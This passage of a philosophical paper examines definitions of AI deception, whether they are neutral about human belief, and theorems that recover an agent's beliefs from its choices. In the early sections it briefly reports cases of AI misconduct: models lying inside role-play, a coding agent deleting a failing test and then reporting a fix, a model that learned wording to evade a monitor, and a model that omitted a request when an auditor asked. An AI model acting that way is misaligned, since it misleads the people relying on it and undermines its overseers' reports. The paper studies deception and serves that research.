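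Smith and colleagues give two cases from Google's Gemini models. In one, from the MASK benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent covering up a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro says falsely that they are, but surrounds the statement with descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In the other, the prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then says that it is Qwen and keeps saying so under most questioning. Telling a model that it can stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK roles, but it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the second prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. An evaluator who only compared each statement with what Gemini says elsewhere would label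 both as lies, though one may be fiction and the other an honest mistake.

Asking the model again doesn't help much, since a model that is keeping up a lie will lie in its next answer too. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to studying animals. If we know two of the three things that matter, an animal's wants, beliefs and actions, we can often work out the third, and we can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate. With a language model, we are unsure of both its wants and its beliefs, and in a pure conversation it takes no actions that we could compare with its words. The researchers think that models working as agents may provide better evidence. For example, if a coding agent reports fixing a bug but actually deleted the test that revealed it, we can compare its report with what it did.

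This criticism applies most to definitions that require the deceiver to have beliefs or goals: the standard definition, Thormann's, the three conditions from Ward's group and, because it mentions goals, Dung's. It also applies to Wu and colleagues' attempt to infer belief from the answer to an easy question. It applies less to Park and colleagues' definition, which requires neither beliefs nor goals, and to the functional account. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications, with rewards that favored some nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had just learned a reflex. On the functional account, either would count as deception if training favored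 the critical language because it misled the monitor.

Belief misalignment measures only the target, which in the experiments is a language model acting as the buyer. If the beliefs of language models shift with the prompt, the buyer's beliefs do too, which could make this measure unreliable. Using a human buyer would remove that difficulty.

### Showing that the deceiver knew

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets a stricter standard. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper argues that elaborate scenarios may similarly prompt models into the behavior researchers are looking for.

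*Lessons from a Chimp* discusses a model that wrote favorable comments about a fictional carmaker at the company's request. When an auditor later asked the model to report any unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The original researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the paper points out that the model may not have classified the request as unethical, in which case it had nothing to report. The paper therefore calls for experiments to establish that a system represents the facts accurately while it misleads someone.

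Definitions that leave out the deceiver's beliefs don't meet this standard. They include Park and colleagues' definition, Tarsney's, and the biologists' conditions that Kenton and colleagues adopted. Thormann's definition meets it because it requires the deceiver to represent φ as false. *Lessons from a Chimp* praises the formal definition by Ward's group for its care, but that definition doesn't meet the standard either, because it counts the bluffing garrison as a deceiver even though the garrison has no belief about its own strength.

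Abdulhai and colleagues partly meet the standard by writing the facts into the seller's prompt, which makes it unlikely that the seller is simply misinformed. But they gave every seller the same house. A seller that calls this neighborhood quiet might call any neighborhood quiet, in which case its words would not show that it had registered the noise. Varying the house would be a better test. If a seller changed the subject to the garage only when the street was loud, we would have some reason to think it knew about the noise it was hiding.

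## Whether the definitions are neutral about the target's mind

Critics often ask whether AI systems have beliefs, but rarely whether the people they mislead do. A definition of deception is neutral about the target's mind if it assumes neither that people have beliefs nor that they lack them, and gives the same verdicts either way. No one who has proposed one of these definitions seems to have asked whether it is neutral, so we have to infer the answer from what they wrote about belief.

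One definition does set a condition on the target. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. The target must be something that "can be said to have beliefs", which includes AI systems and groups.

| Definition | What it requires of the deceiver | What it requires of the target |
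|---|---|---|
| Standard (Carson) | intends the false belief and does not believe φ | falsely believes φ |
| Park and colleagues | systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than truth | has false beliefs |
| Tarsney | makes a statement | has beliefs that tend to move away from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions |
| Dung | has goals, in a thin sense, that the false beliefs serve | has false beliefs or lacks true ones |
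| Apollo Research | systematically attempts to cause a false belief, for some outcome | can be said to have beliefs |
| Thormann | g-believes that φ is false and g-desires the effect on the target | g-believes φ, or fails to g-believe that it is false (ordinary belief will do if the target is human) |
| Chen and colleagues | gains, and has a belief out of line with the target's | forms a belief and acts rationally on it |
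| Searcy and Nowicki; Kenton and colleagues | benefits from the response | registers something and responds in a way that is appropriate if it means X |
| Skyrms | systematically sends misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense | has probabilities that the signal changes |
| Artiga and Paternotte | has a trait or state with the function of misinforming | enters a state that represents the world falsely |
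| Ward and colleagues | intends the target's decision and fails the belief test for φ | passes the belief test for φ, which is false |

Seven of the eleven rows rely on ordinary beliefs when the target is human. Park and colleagues treat the AI system and its human target differently because they think it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs, while the false beliefs these systems cause are "easily observed". An eliminativist would say that Park and colleagues observed only what people said and did.

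Apollo Research counts an unsuccessful attempt as deception, so perhaps an AI system could meet its definition by attempting to cause a false belief even if there are no beliefs. People can attempt the impossible, as alchemists did when they tried to work on the spirit in a metal. But the definition still requires a target that can be said to have beliefs. An eliminativist could reply that people can be *said* to have them, just as people once said that the wind was angry, but that it isn't true. She would also object to talk of attempts if an attempt requires an intention, because she thinks intentions belong to the same mistaken theory as beliefs.

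Ward and colleagues apply the same test to the AI and the human, so passing it means the same thing for both.

### Three ways to take the belief test

In the war game, the army passes the test for believing that the garrison is strong, because it holds off but would have attacked if it had observed that the garrison was weak. This result has at least three interpretations.

- **A label.** "Believes φ" is shorthand for this pattern of actual and possible behavior. Any other word would do.
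- **An account of belief.** Believing φ consists in having this pattern of behavior.
- **A sign of belief.** The pattern is evidence of some further state inside the army, or inside its commander.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views of the disposition to act as though something is true: it is either "tantamount to" believing it or only an outward sign of belief. Its example is an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head. If a behavioral test gives an account of belief, Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points. If the test detects a sign of belief, he probably believes it, though opening his head might show otherwise. If "belief" is only a label for passing the test, applying it to Rudolfo means only that he passes.

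An eliminativist can accept the label "belief", since she agrees with the realist about what the army does and would do. But either of them may object that the definition gives the word a new meaning. Defining "courage" as flying toward fire would make moths courageous, but it would teach us nothing about courage. If the objection is right, "deception" has a new meaning too, and readers may misunderstand a report that an AI system deceived no one.

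If the test is an account of what belief is, then eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, is false whenever anything passes. The army passes by holding off from a fort, so it has a belief, and we can conclude this without examining a brain. If passing is instead a sign of belief, the test presupposes realism, because behavior can't be a sign of beliefs that don't exist.

The short paper by Ward and colleagues contains phrases that suit all three. They aim at "side-stepping the contentious ascription of theory of mind to AI systems", which suggests a label. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand other minds, but here it seems to mean having a mind.) But they also say that their definition of deception "captures the philosophical concept", and a mere label has nothing to capture. They require behavior to respond to φ so that belief "can be inferred" from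 it, as if belief were something beyond the behavior. That wording also fits a label, because nobody can observe everything an agent would do, so even a pattern of behavior has to be inferred.

They want to avoid the dispute about AI systems. They do not mention the parallel dispute about humans, although the definition allows the target to be human.

### What Churchland's argument threatens

Some critics maintain that eliminativism is incoherent, in which case it would not matter here. They argue that a statement means something only if it expresses a belief, so the statement that there are no beliefs would be meaningless. Churchland replies that this assumes a theory of meaning that already includes beliefs. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which someone in the seventeenth century might have argued that a person who denies vital spirit refutes himself, since without it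 he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. That argument fails because the existence of vital spirit is what the speaker disputes.

Which use of the belief test is at risk depends on what Churchland thinks a belief is supposed to be. He compares "believes that p" with "has a mass of n kilograms". Laws of physics relate numbers, so a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. Common-sense psychology has laws that relate propositions in the same way. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q, barring confusion or distraction. Someone who fears that p wants p not to be the case. Churchland distinguishes this view from behaviorism, since the network of laws that gives "belief" its meaning connects inner states to one another as well as to outward behavior.

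Churchland thinks this network describes us badly. It explains little about how someone catches a fly ball on the run or hits a moving car with a snowball. Its account of learning is also flawed, because it treats learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, which people must themselves learn to do. People also apply it to fewer things than they once did. They used to explain the sea by its fury and the moon by its jealousy, and only in the last two or three thousand years have they restricted such explanations to humans and the higher animals.

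This argument is most damaging to the test when the test is treated as a sign of belief. In their appendix, Park and colleagues quote Jerry Fodor's conditions for a theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The theory must posit states that can be true or false of the world (or satisfied by it) and that have causal powers, and the generalizations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of those states. Churchland mainly attacks the last condition. Something in the thief's brain causes him to go through the window, but if those generalizations aren't largely true of it, it isn't a belief, and the break-in isn't a sign of one.

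As an account of belief, the test is open to Churchland's parody, in which an alchemist redefines "ensouled by mercury" as a set of dispositions to shine, melt and so on. Churchland adds that alchemists really could make gold in this weakened sense of "gold", and in a variety of ways. He objects that this kind of defense would have worked just as well for any "haywire" set of inner states that folklore happened to ascribe to people. He also objects that it assumes the common-sense terms pick out what is important about thinking creatures, which is the point in dispute.

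Whether these complaints succeed depends on whether "belief" is a word like "gold" or a word like "poison". "Gold" names a substance with a particular hidden nature, so a metal that only looks like gold is not gold. "Poison" covers substances that harm people in different ways, such as arsenic and cyanide. Neuroscientists could discover that there are no beliefs if "belief" is like "gold", but if it is like "poison", they could discover only that beliefs work in surprising ways.

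*Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) gives some support to the comparison with poison. It argues that we lack sufficient reason to think either that beliefs are internal states that cause actions or that everyday psychology is committed to this view. If the householder wasn't making a claim about the inside of the thief's head when she said what he believed, no discovery there would prove her wrong.

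Churchland says that eliminativism is "strictly consistent" with the idea that the essence of a thinking system is its abstract functional organization. He denies only that the right description of that organization will look much like common-sense psychology. He could therefore let researchers call the army's behavior "belief", as a chemist could let a jeweler call any shiny yellow metal "gold", provided that the customers know what the jeweler means by the word.

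### From explaining to existing

Park and colleagues, by contrast, favor functionalism about belief in their appendix, partly because scientists can study complex patterns of behavior, and partly because creatures with very different brains seem to share mental states. Mammals, birds and octopuses can all feel pain, for example. They also quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

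They accept such a theory because they think that if we cannot explain something's behavior without appealing to beliefs and desires, we have good reason to think that it has them. For example, CICERO told an opponent that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, and we can explain this by saying that it wanted to win by building trust. Many functionalists would count the power of this explanation as evidence that CICERO really had that goal.

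Park and colleagues begin their argument with human beings, whose behavior we ordinarily explain by what they wanted and what they thought would achieve it. This gives a reason to reject eliminativism about targets, the view that they have no beliefs, before the argument turns to AI. If the argument fails for machines, because language models only play roles or only predict words, Park and colleagues say that we can still test whether outputs induce true or false beliefs in humans. Every fallback about the machine therefore assumes that people have beliefs, and they offer no fallback if that assumption is false.

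An eliminativist will ask how long an explanation has to remain indispensable. Park and colleagues trace their test to Quine, who applied it to our best scientific theories. Vital spirit would have passed that test in the seventeenth century, because people knew of no serious alternative explanation of life. This doesn't make the argument a bad one, since it is meant to give good reason for its conclusion, and good reasons sometimes lead to false conclusions. Nobody can yet predict a burglary from the state of the burglar's neurons, so Park and colleagues can reasonably bet that beliefs are real, but their position is not neutral because that bet favors realism.

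### Beliefs as patterns

The usefulness of belief can also support a more modest conclusion. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centers of gravity. Nobody finds a center of gravity by taking an object apart, but it helps us understand how the object behaves. Dennett also defines his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, as an example of a point that is well defined but useless.

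Dennett measures a description's usefulness by how much it lets us leave out. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong color, we can describe the picture as "black and white stripes" plus about 90 bits of exceptions, because ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if that description has exceptions or nobody has thought of it.

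Describing people in terms of their beliefs makes the descriptions much shorter. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but we could never do it by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from his eye to his muscles. Dennett notes that Churchland agrees, having called common-sense psychology a "marvelous intellectual achievement" in 1979. But Churchland expects neuroscientists to replace it. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to be worth using, and he is willing to bet against Churchland.

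For Dennett, then, the thief really does have a false belief, and the standard definition applies to him. This is close to taking the belief test as an account of belief, except that Dennett thinks two incompatible ascriptions can fit someone equally well. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe different beliefs to a woman named Ella. Both predict her behavior well in the long run, but they disagree about some cases, and each dismisses his own failed predictions as noise.

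Suppose a salesman falsely tells Ella that a car has never been in an accident, and she buys it. Brown interprets Ella as believing the salesman, and Jones does not. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about whether the salesman deceived her. The functional test is whether she would still have bought the car if she had seen the accident record, and this may well have a definite answer. But Jones can treat this one purchase as noise, which the test does not allow for.

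Dennett has also put the view more starkly. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 summary of what he saw as an emerging consensus among philosophers of his kind, that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", but that talk of them is "practically indispensable". Someone who thinks this can still use the standard definition, just as astronomers still talk about sunrise, which seems close to neutrality. Churchland could not accept this view as it stands, though, because he expects that people will one day be able to do without talk of beliefs.

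### Beliefs as stereotypes

Liberal dispositionalists, who count private dispositions as well as outward behavior, offer another middle position. Schwitzgebel (2000) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to fit a stereotype. Someone who fits it will look in the fridge when she wants a beer and offer one to a thirsty guest. She will also be surprised if the fridge is empty, and will conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and some failures to fit the stereotype are excusable. If speaking would set off a bomb, Joe's silence is no reason to doubt that he believes there is beer in his fridge.

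The functional test checks only one disposition, which on Schwitzgebel's account does not settle what someone believes. The commander with orders never to attack fails the test for the belief that the garrison is strong. But he would be surprised to find it weak, and he would plan his supplies for a long siege if asked to. His orders also excuse his failure to attack. Schwitzgebel would presumably say that he believes the garrison is strong.

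Some people only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though their own were superior. It is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. The same could be true of the target of a deception. Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient that a worthless supplement cures anxiety. She recommends it to her friends and feels hopeful about it, but when she is really anxious she reaches for her prescription. If she only half fits the stereotype for believing that the supplement works, it is unclear under the standard definition whether the chatbot deceived her.

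Schwitzgebel thinks such cases are a problem for the view that beliefs are stored representations, since a representation seems to be either present or absent. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* and dispute that it handles these cases better.

He offers the account as what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a somewhat confused everyday concept with a similar but more precise and useful one. This may also be the most charitable way to understand Ward and colleagues, since it would explain why they check their definition against familiar examples but decline to discuss minds. An explication need not reveal what belief was all along, so it doesn't refute eliminativism by definition. But it must stay close enough to the everyday concept to replace it, and this one counts an open bribe as deception,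 which is a reason to think it is not close enough.

### Do the verdicts stay the same?

So far the label looks like the best candidate for neutrality. But a neutral definition must also classify the same cases as deception whether or not beliefs exist. This seems easy at first, because an eliminativist and a realist about beliefs can watch the same people and record the same behavior.

Suppose a chatbot tells 100 walkers that a dangerous bridge is safe, and 70 cross it. Another 100 read the engineer's certificate for a sound bridge that looks identical, and 72 cross. A third 100 see the cracks in the dangerous bridge, and 5 cross. The chatbot's group behaves almost exactly like people who have observed that a bridge is safe, and very differently from those who have observed that it is not. Both philosophers can agree that this group as a whole passes the test for believing that the bridge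 is safe, as long as "believing" is only a label.

Nobody ran such an experiment in the war game. We inferred what the army would do if it observed a weak garrison from its payoffs. That inference assumes that agents act to get the outcomes they prefer when they can see how, which is an idealized version of one of the laws that Churchland thinks may be false. A calculated verdict therefore depends on common-sense psychology even when the meaning of "belief" does not. To stay neutral, researchers would have to measure what people do.

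Measuring would still not guarantee many positive verdicts. In one of Churchland's scenarios, neuroscientists find that the real states of the brain are like solids in a space of four or five dimensions. A confidently asserted sentence is a one-dimensional projection of such a state, like a shadow on a wall. What people say might then be a poor guide to what else they do. Suppose that 90 of the chatbot's 100 walkers tell a researcher that the bridge is safe, but only 12 cross it, 40 send their luggage across, and these choices have little to do with one another. The walkers pass the test on what they say but fail it on where they walk, so they are not acting as though any single φ were true.

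If people were generally like this, the functional definition would find little deception, although a chatbot could still send a dozen people onto a dangerous bridge. A realist could say that most of the walkers had a false belief and that other motives kept them off the bridge. An eliminativist would say that the test missed nothing, because there was no belief. The definition gives both of them the same verdict on the same data. But it doesn't settle in advance how often people will pass the test, because that depends on how consistent their behavior is, and realists and eliminativists partly disagree about that.

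This is probably not a serious problem for ordinary fraud, since most of the failures Churchland lists are in other areas. But he does suspect that some of the everyday success of common-sense psychology comes from "selective application and forced interpretation", meaning that we use the theory where it works and explain away the misses. Researchers can guard against this by choosing φ, and which decisions to count, before they see what people do.

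### Observing, knowing and misinforming

Sahbane and colleagues changed "know" to "observe" in the belief test, which also matters for neutrality. If knowing requires believing, the original test defines belief in terms of a state that already includes it, and an eliminativist must deny that anyone knows anything in this sense. But she can accept observing in a causal graph, which even a thermostat can do.

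"Observed" is less neutral when the target is a person. A walker can stand in front of a cracked bridge without noticing the cracks, or mistake them for shadows. We would normally say she has observed that the bridge is unsafe only if she takes this in, which sounds a lot like coming to believe it. Researchers can avoid the problem by describing exactly what they show her, such as a certificate or a photograph of the cracks, but the verdict may then depend on what they choose. Suppose 72 walkers in 100 cross after reading a certificate, and 95 cross after watching a loaded truck go over. The 70 who crossed on the chatbot's word then acted almost as though they had observed that the bridge was safe if observing means reading the certificate, but not if it means watching the truck. "Observed" is still the safer word, as long as the experimenter says what counts as observing.

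Artiga and Paternotte avoid the word "belief" in another way, by requiring only a state that represents the world falsely. Some marine bacteria, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could have such a state without having beliefs. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske would say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, though he does not think the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs. Someone who held a strong magnet above the water could presumably make the bacteria misrepresent that direction and swim upward.

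An eliminativist could accept that people have misinformative states. Churchland rejects states that obey the laws of common-sense psychology, not every state that carries information. Even in his scenario about brain states with several dimensions, he says that people's utterances carry significant information about those states. "Misinformative state" is therefore more neutral about the target's mind than "false belief".

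It is still not perfectly neutral, however, because it requires something that can be false. In another of Churchland's scenarios, people adopt a new language that matches the brain better than ours does, and its expressions are neither true nor false. If the states that guide our behavior turned out to be like that, none of them would represent the world falsely, though some might still guide us badly. A definition of deception would then have to be based on worse guidance instead of falsehood, perhaps in the way we can say that a map distorts a coastline without identifying any false statement in it.

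In Churchland's strangest scenario, people communicate without language, through an artificial version of the bundle of about 200 million fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. He estimates that this link could carry more than 200 million bits a second, against fewer than 500 for spoken English. A hockey player linked to her teammates could send one of them a corrupted signal to make him miss the puck. This resembles deception, but there may be no φ that he falsely accepts. The standard and causal definitions both require a φ, so without one neither would apply. Skyrms's definition might cover the case if the signal moved the receiver's probabilities away from where the puck really was.

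Thormann's g-beliefs require no mind, but they must be able to vary separately from g-desires, and this separation of information from motivation is also central to common-sense psychology. If human brain states did not divide up in this way, a thermostat could have a false g-belief about the temperature while the people in the room had no g-beliefs. Thormann's interpretationist version would avoid this odd result wherever ascribing g-beliefs to people remained the best explanation of what they do.

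### What a prohibition would protect

If a legislature banned AI systems from deceiving people and defined deception by the functional test, what the law protected would depend on how the legislature understood the test.

If the law used this test to define deception, it would protect people only when being misled changes their decisions. It would protect walkers whom a chatbot sends onto a dangerous bridge if they would have stayed off after seeing the cracks. This protection would not depend on whether beliefs exist. But the law would not protect walkers who would have crossed anyway, or a reader who picks up a falsehood that never affects what she does. The European ban on deceptive techniques has a similar limit.

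If the test is an account of belief, the law would cover the same cases and courts could use the same evidence, but lawmakers could justify the law differently, as protecting people's grasp of the truth. On this account, having a true belief is being ready to act as the facts require. If lawmakers preferred Schwitzgebel's wider account, they would also have to protect the reader, who is disposed to repeat the falsehood silently to herself and to feel surprise when someone corrects her. The functional test would then be too narrow for the law's purpose.

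If passing the test is only a sign of belief, then the law protects people's beliefs, and their behavior is just evidence that someone has misled them. A company could defend itself by arguing that a customer who acted as though a claim were true never believed it. The reader who never acts on her false belief would have as good a complaint as the walkers, though it would be harder to prove.

On this last understanding, Churchland's thesis would mean that the law protects something that does not exist. It might still be a good law. A seventeenth-century law against depriving people of their vital spirit would have protected their lives, even though there is no such thing. Churchland thinks that people will have to reconstruct norms in terms of a mature neuroscience, rather than give them up along with beliefs. Lawmakers would then have to explain what was so bad about false beliefs, and much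 of their explanation would concern what happens to people like those on the dangerous bridge.

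## Whether behavior settles what the target believes

A realist who treats behavior as a sign of belief has to show that the sign is reliable. Several theorems about agents seem to help. They show that if an agent performs well enough across enough changes in its environment or enough different goals, an observer can infer from its choices what it intends or how it believes the world works.

### When the two tests for intention agree

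Ward and colleagues prove that comparing expected utilities (the subjective test for intention) and watching whether the agent changes its policy once an outcome is guaranteed (the behavioral test) give the same verdict under two conditions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the best policy after every possible change to the game.
2. It follows its policy *π* instead of an alternative *π′* only if *π* earns strictly more.

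For the first half of the proof, suppose the guarantee makes the agent switch from *π* to *π′*, although the agent did not intend the outcome by the subjective test. Failing that test means that *π* earns more than *π′* even with the outcome guaranteed under *π′*. The guarantee doesn't change what *π* earns, because it only fixes what *π* would have brought about. So *π* is still the better policy, and an agent that switches away from it is not optimal. For the second half, suppose the agent did intend the outcome. Then *π′* with the guarantee earns at least as much as *π*. If it earns more, an optimal agent switches. If they earn the same, optimality alone doesn't determine the choice, but the second condition makes the agent switch.

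The case of Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, shows why the first condition matters. Suppose he hears that Alice's car will be destroyed anyway, loses his nerve and leaves the garage standing. This is a mistake, because the payout is worth more to him than the garage, but the behavioral test now implies that he had meant to destroy the car.

The second condition matters because ties are common. For example, the video recommender would have done just as well with the wrong genre if waking users were sure to watch. If it kept showing addictive videos just because it was already showing them, it would pass the subjective test but fail the behavioral one. People would often fail this condition too, because they tend to stick with what they are doing when nothing is at stake.

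The theorem also uses a single causal model for both tests, so the agent and the observer must share it. The army outside the fort can meet this condition, but an AI that mistakes a test of honesty for a test of capability cannot, because it is wrong about the game. The theorem is also about intention, so it is not enough for a realist about the target's beliefs.

### Recovering a probability from choices

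Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result that is closer to belief. Their agent makes one decision, and they assume that

- the observer knows the agent's utility function,
- the decision does not influence anything in the environment that in turn affects the agent's utility, so that predicting the weather qualifies and steering a ship does not,
- no single policy is best whatever the environment is like, and
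- the observer can see which policy the agent would adopt under every mixture of "local interventions", each of which resets or shifts a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent knows which mixture is in force.

If the agent is optimal every time, the observer can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. This holds for almost all such problems. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as problems where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent's expected utility can fall short of the best by up to δ, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

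The method is to mix two interventions and find the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the army assigns probability *p* to the garrison's being strong. We tell it that there is a probability *q* that the garrison is the original one, and that otherwise the enemy has swapped in a weak one. Holding off now earns *pq* on average and attacking earns 1 − *pq*. These are equal when *pq* is 1/2, so we can find the *q* at which the army starts to attack and calculate *p* as 1/(2*q*). The functional test for belief treats an army that is 99% sure of a strong garrison the same as one that is 51% sure. Under the mixed intervention, the first holds off until the chance of a swap reaches about 49%, while the second attacks once that chance passes 2%.

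### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

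Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Richens and colleagues prove that for any *n* above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals that both require trying the action *n* times. The first goal is met if the action leads to the chosen state at most *r* times, and the second if it does so more than *r* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A good agent picks the first goal once *r* passes the median number of times the action would lead to that state, which is about *P*(*n* + 1), where *P* is the probability being estimated. If the agent switches near *r* = 70 out of 100 tries, *P* is near 0.7.

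When *P* = 1/2 and *n* = 201, the error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. There is no useful bound for an agent with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for every value of *P*, so nothing about *P* can be inferred from its policy.

The bound is also loose for rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and *n* is again 201, the error can be as large as 0.003, three times *P*, even for a perfect agent. People lie about risks like a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bridge will collapse, and an agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned that probability.

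### Why the theorem does not fit a deceived target

The theorem recovers the true probability because the agent succeeds at goals that depend on it, so the proof works best for people whom nobody has deceived. Someone who is badly wrong about a bridge, for example, will fail at some goals that depend on the bridge, and the theorem doesn't apply in her case. If it did, the bound would limit how wrong she could be.

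Richens and colleagues describe a variant that better suits a deceived target. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, and the same procedure then recovers the model. But as they point out, this amounts to assuming that the agent has a model. A realist can therefore use the variant to find out what a target believes, but not to convince an eliminativist that the target believes anything. Richens and colleagues make a related objection to Leonard Savage's classic theorem, which derives beliefs and utilities from choices that obey certain axioms. It may be possible to assign a model and a utility function to an agent that chooses purely at random, even though such an agent plainly needs no model to choose.

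Later papers have relaxed the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below 1/2. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that flips a coin between two opposite goals succeeds half the time. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper achieves at least half the best possible rate and would qualify at δ = 1/2 without knowing anything.

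A more direct challenge concerns the demand for competence at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic agent considers only the current state and its goal, and is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it breaks the bound. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose difficulty depends on that transition. For δ below 1/2, the error for a certified transition is at most

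(1/(1 − 2δ)) × ( 1/(2(*n* + 1)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) ).

With *P* at 1/2, δ at 0.1 and *n* at 50, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the original bound. A walker could then count as knowing her own street but not the bridge. But the examiner must know the true *P*, because the procedure checks whether it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues prove that outside the certified pieces, any model that fits the agent's behavior must differ noticeably from the truth. That comes fairly close to proving that the agent has something wrong, though it doesn't show that the agent has a belief.

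In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the worst case with an average, so an agent may fail badly at some goals. Richens and colleagues had already found that this could work in a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, yet its average error shrank as it learned to handle deeper ones. Nayebi also identifies two limits. First, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test, so these theorems don't cover the reader whose false belief about cracking knuckles affects nothing she will ever do. Second, a recovered model gives the effects of each action but generally not what would have happened on the same occasion after a different one. The subjective test for intention also needs that information because it compares policies setting by setting.

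### Two people cross a bridge

A chatbot tells Anna and Ben that a dangerous bridge is safe. Either of them would lose 100 points by falling into the river and none by staying on the near bank. Anna wants to save a few minutes, which is worth 10 points to her, and she is 95% sure the bridge is safe. Ben has a sick child on the other side, so crossing is worth 100 points to him, but he is only 60% sure it is safe.

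Both cross, because Anna expects to gain 4.5 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100) and Ben expects to gain 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). Both would also have crossed if they had observed that the bridge was safe, and neither would have crossed if they had observed that it was not. So both pass the functional test for believing that the bridge is safe, even though Anna was deceived and Ben took a desperate gamble.

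Further choices can separate them:

| Further choice | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cross after learning of a 10% chance that vandals have since cut the supports | no (average −5.95) | yes (average +8) |
| Pay 10 points for a reliable inspection first | no (worth 5 to her) | yes (worth 40 to him) |
| Win a small prize if the bridge is safe, or win the same prize with an 80% chance | bets on the bridge | takes the 80% chance |

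The first choice is the kind that Richens and Everitt use, and it is easy to misread. Anna is more confident than Ben, but she turns back first because she has so little to gain from crossing. She stops crossing when the chance of vandalism passes 4%, and Ben stops when it passes 17%. An observer who knew what crossing was worth to each of them could calculate from these thresholds that Anna was 95% sure and Ben 60%. An observer who wrongly assumed that crossing was worth 100 points to both would conclude that Anna was 52% sure and Ben 60%, and so would wrongly rank Ben as more confident. The inspection has the same drawback, since Ben would give up more for it partly because he has more at stake.

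The bet works better because the observer doesn't need to know how much Anna or Ben wants to cross. The observer can vary the 80% to find where each of them switches, which is 95% for Anna and 60% for Ben. This assumes the prize is worth as much to them if the bridge is dangerous as if it is safe. If Ben would need the money to hire a boat, he would value it more when the bridge is dangerous, and his bets would make him look less confident than he is.

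Even a perfect measurement of the probability Ben assigns to the bridge being safe doesn't settle whether he *believes* it is. Someone has to decide how high a probability counts as belief, and the theorems don't provide a cutoff. Definitions that measure how far a target's probabilities move, such as Tarsney's, don't need one.

### What an observer can learn about a person

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two familiar methods. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. Their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal. When the target is human, we often have only part of the policy and must guess both the goal and the model. We can ask a volunteer to pursue a goal we choose, but she will still have other goals, such as staying dry.

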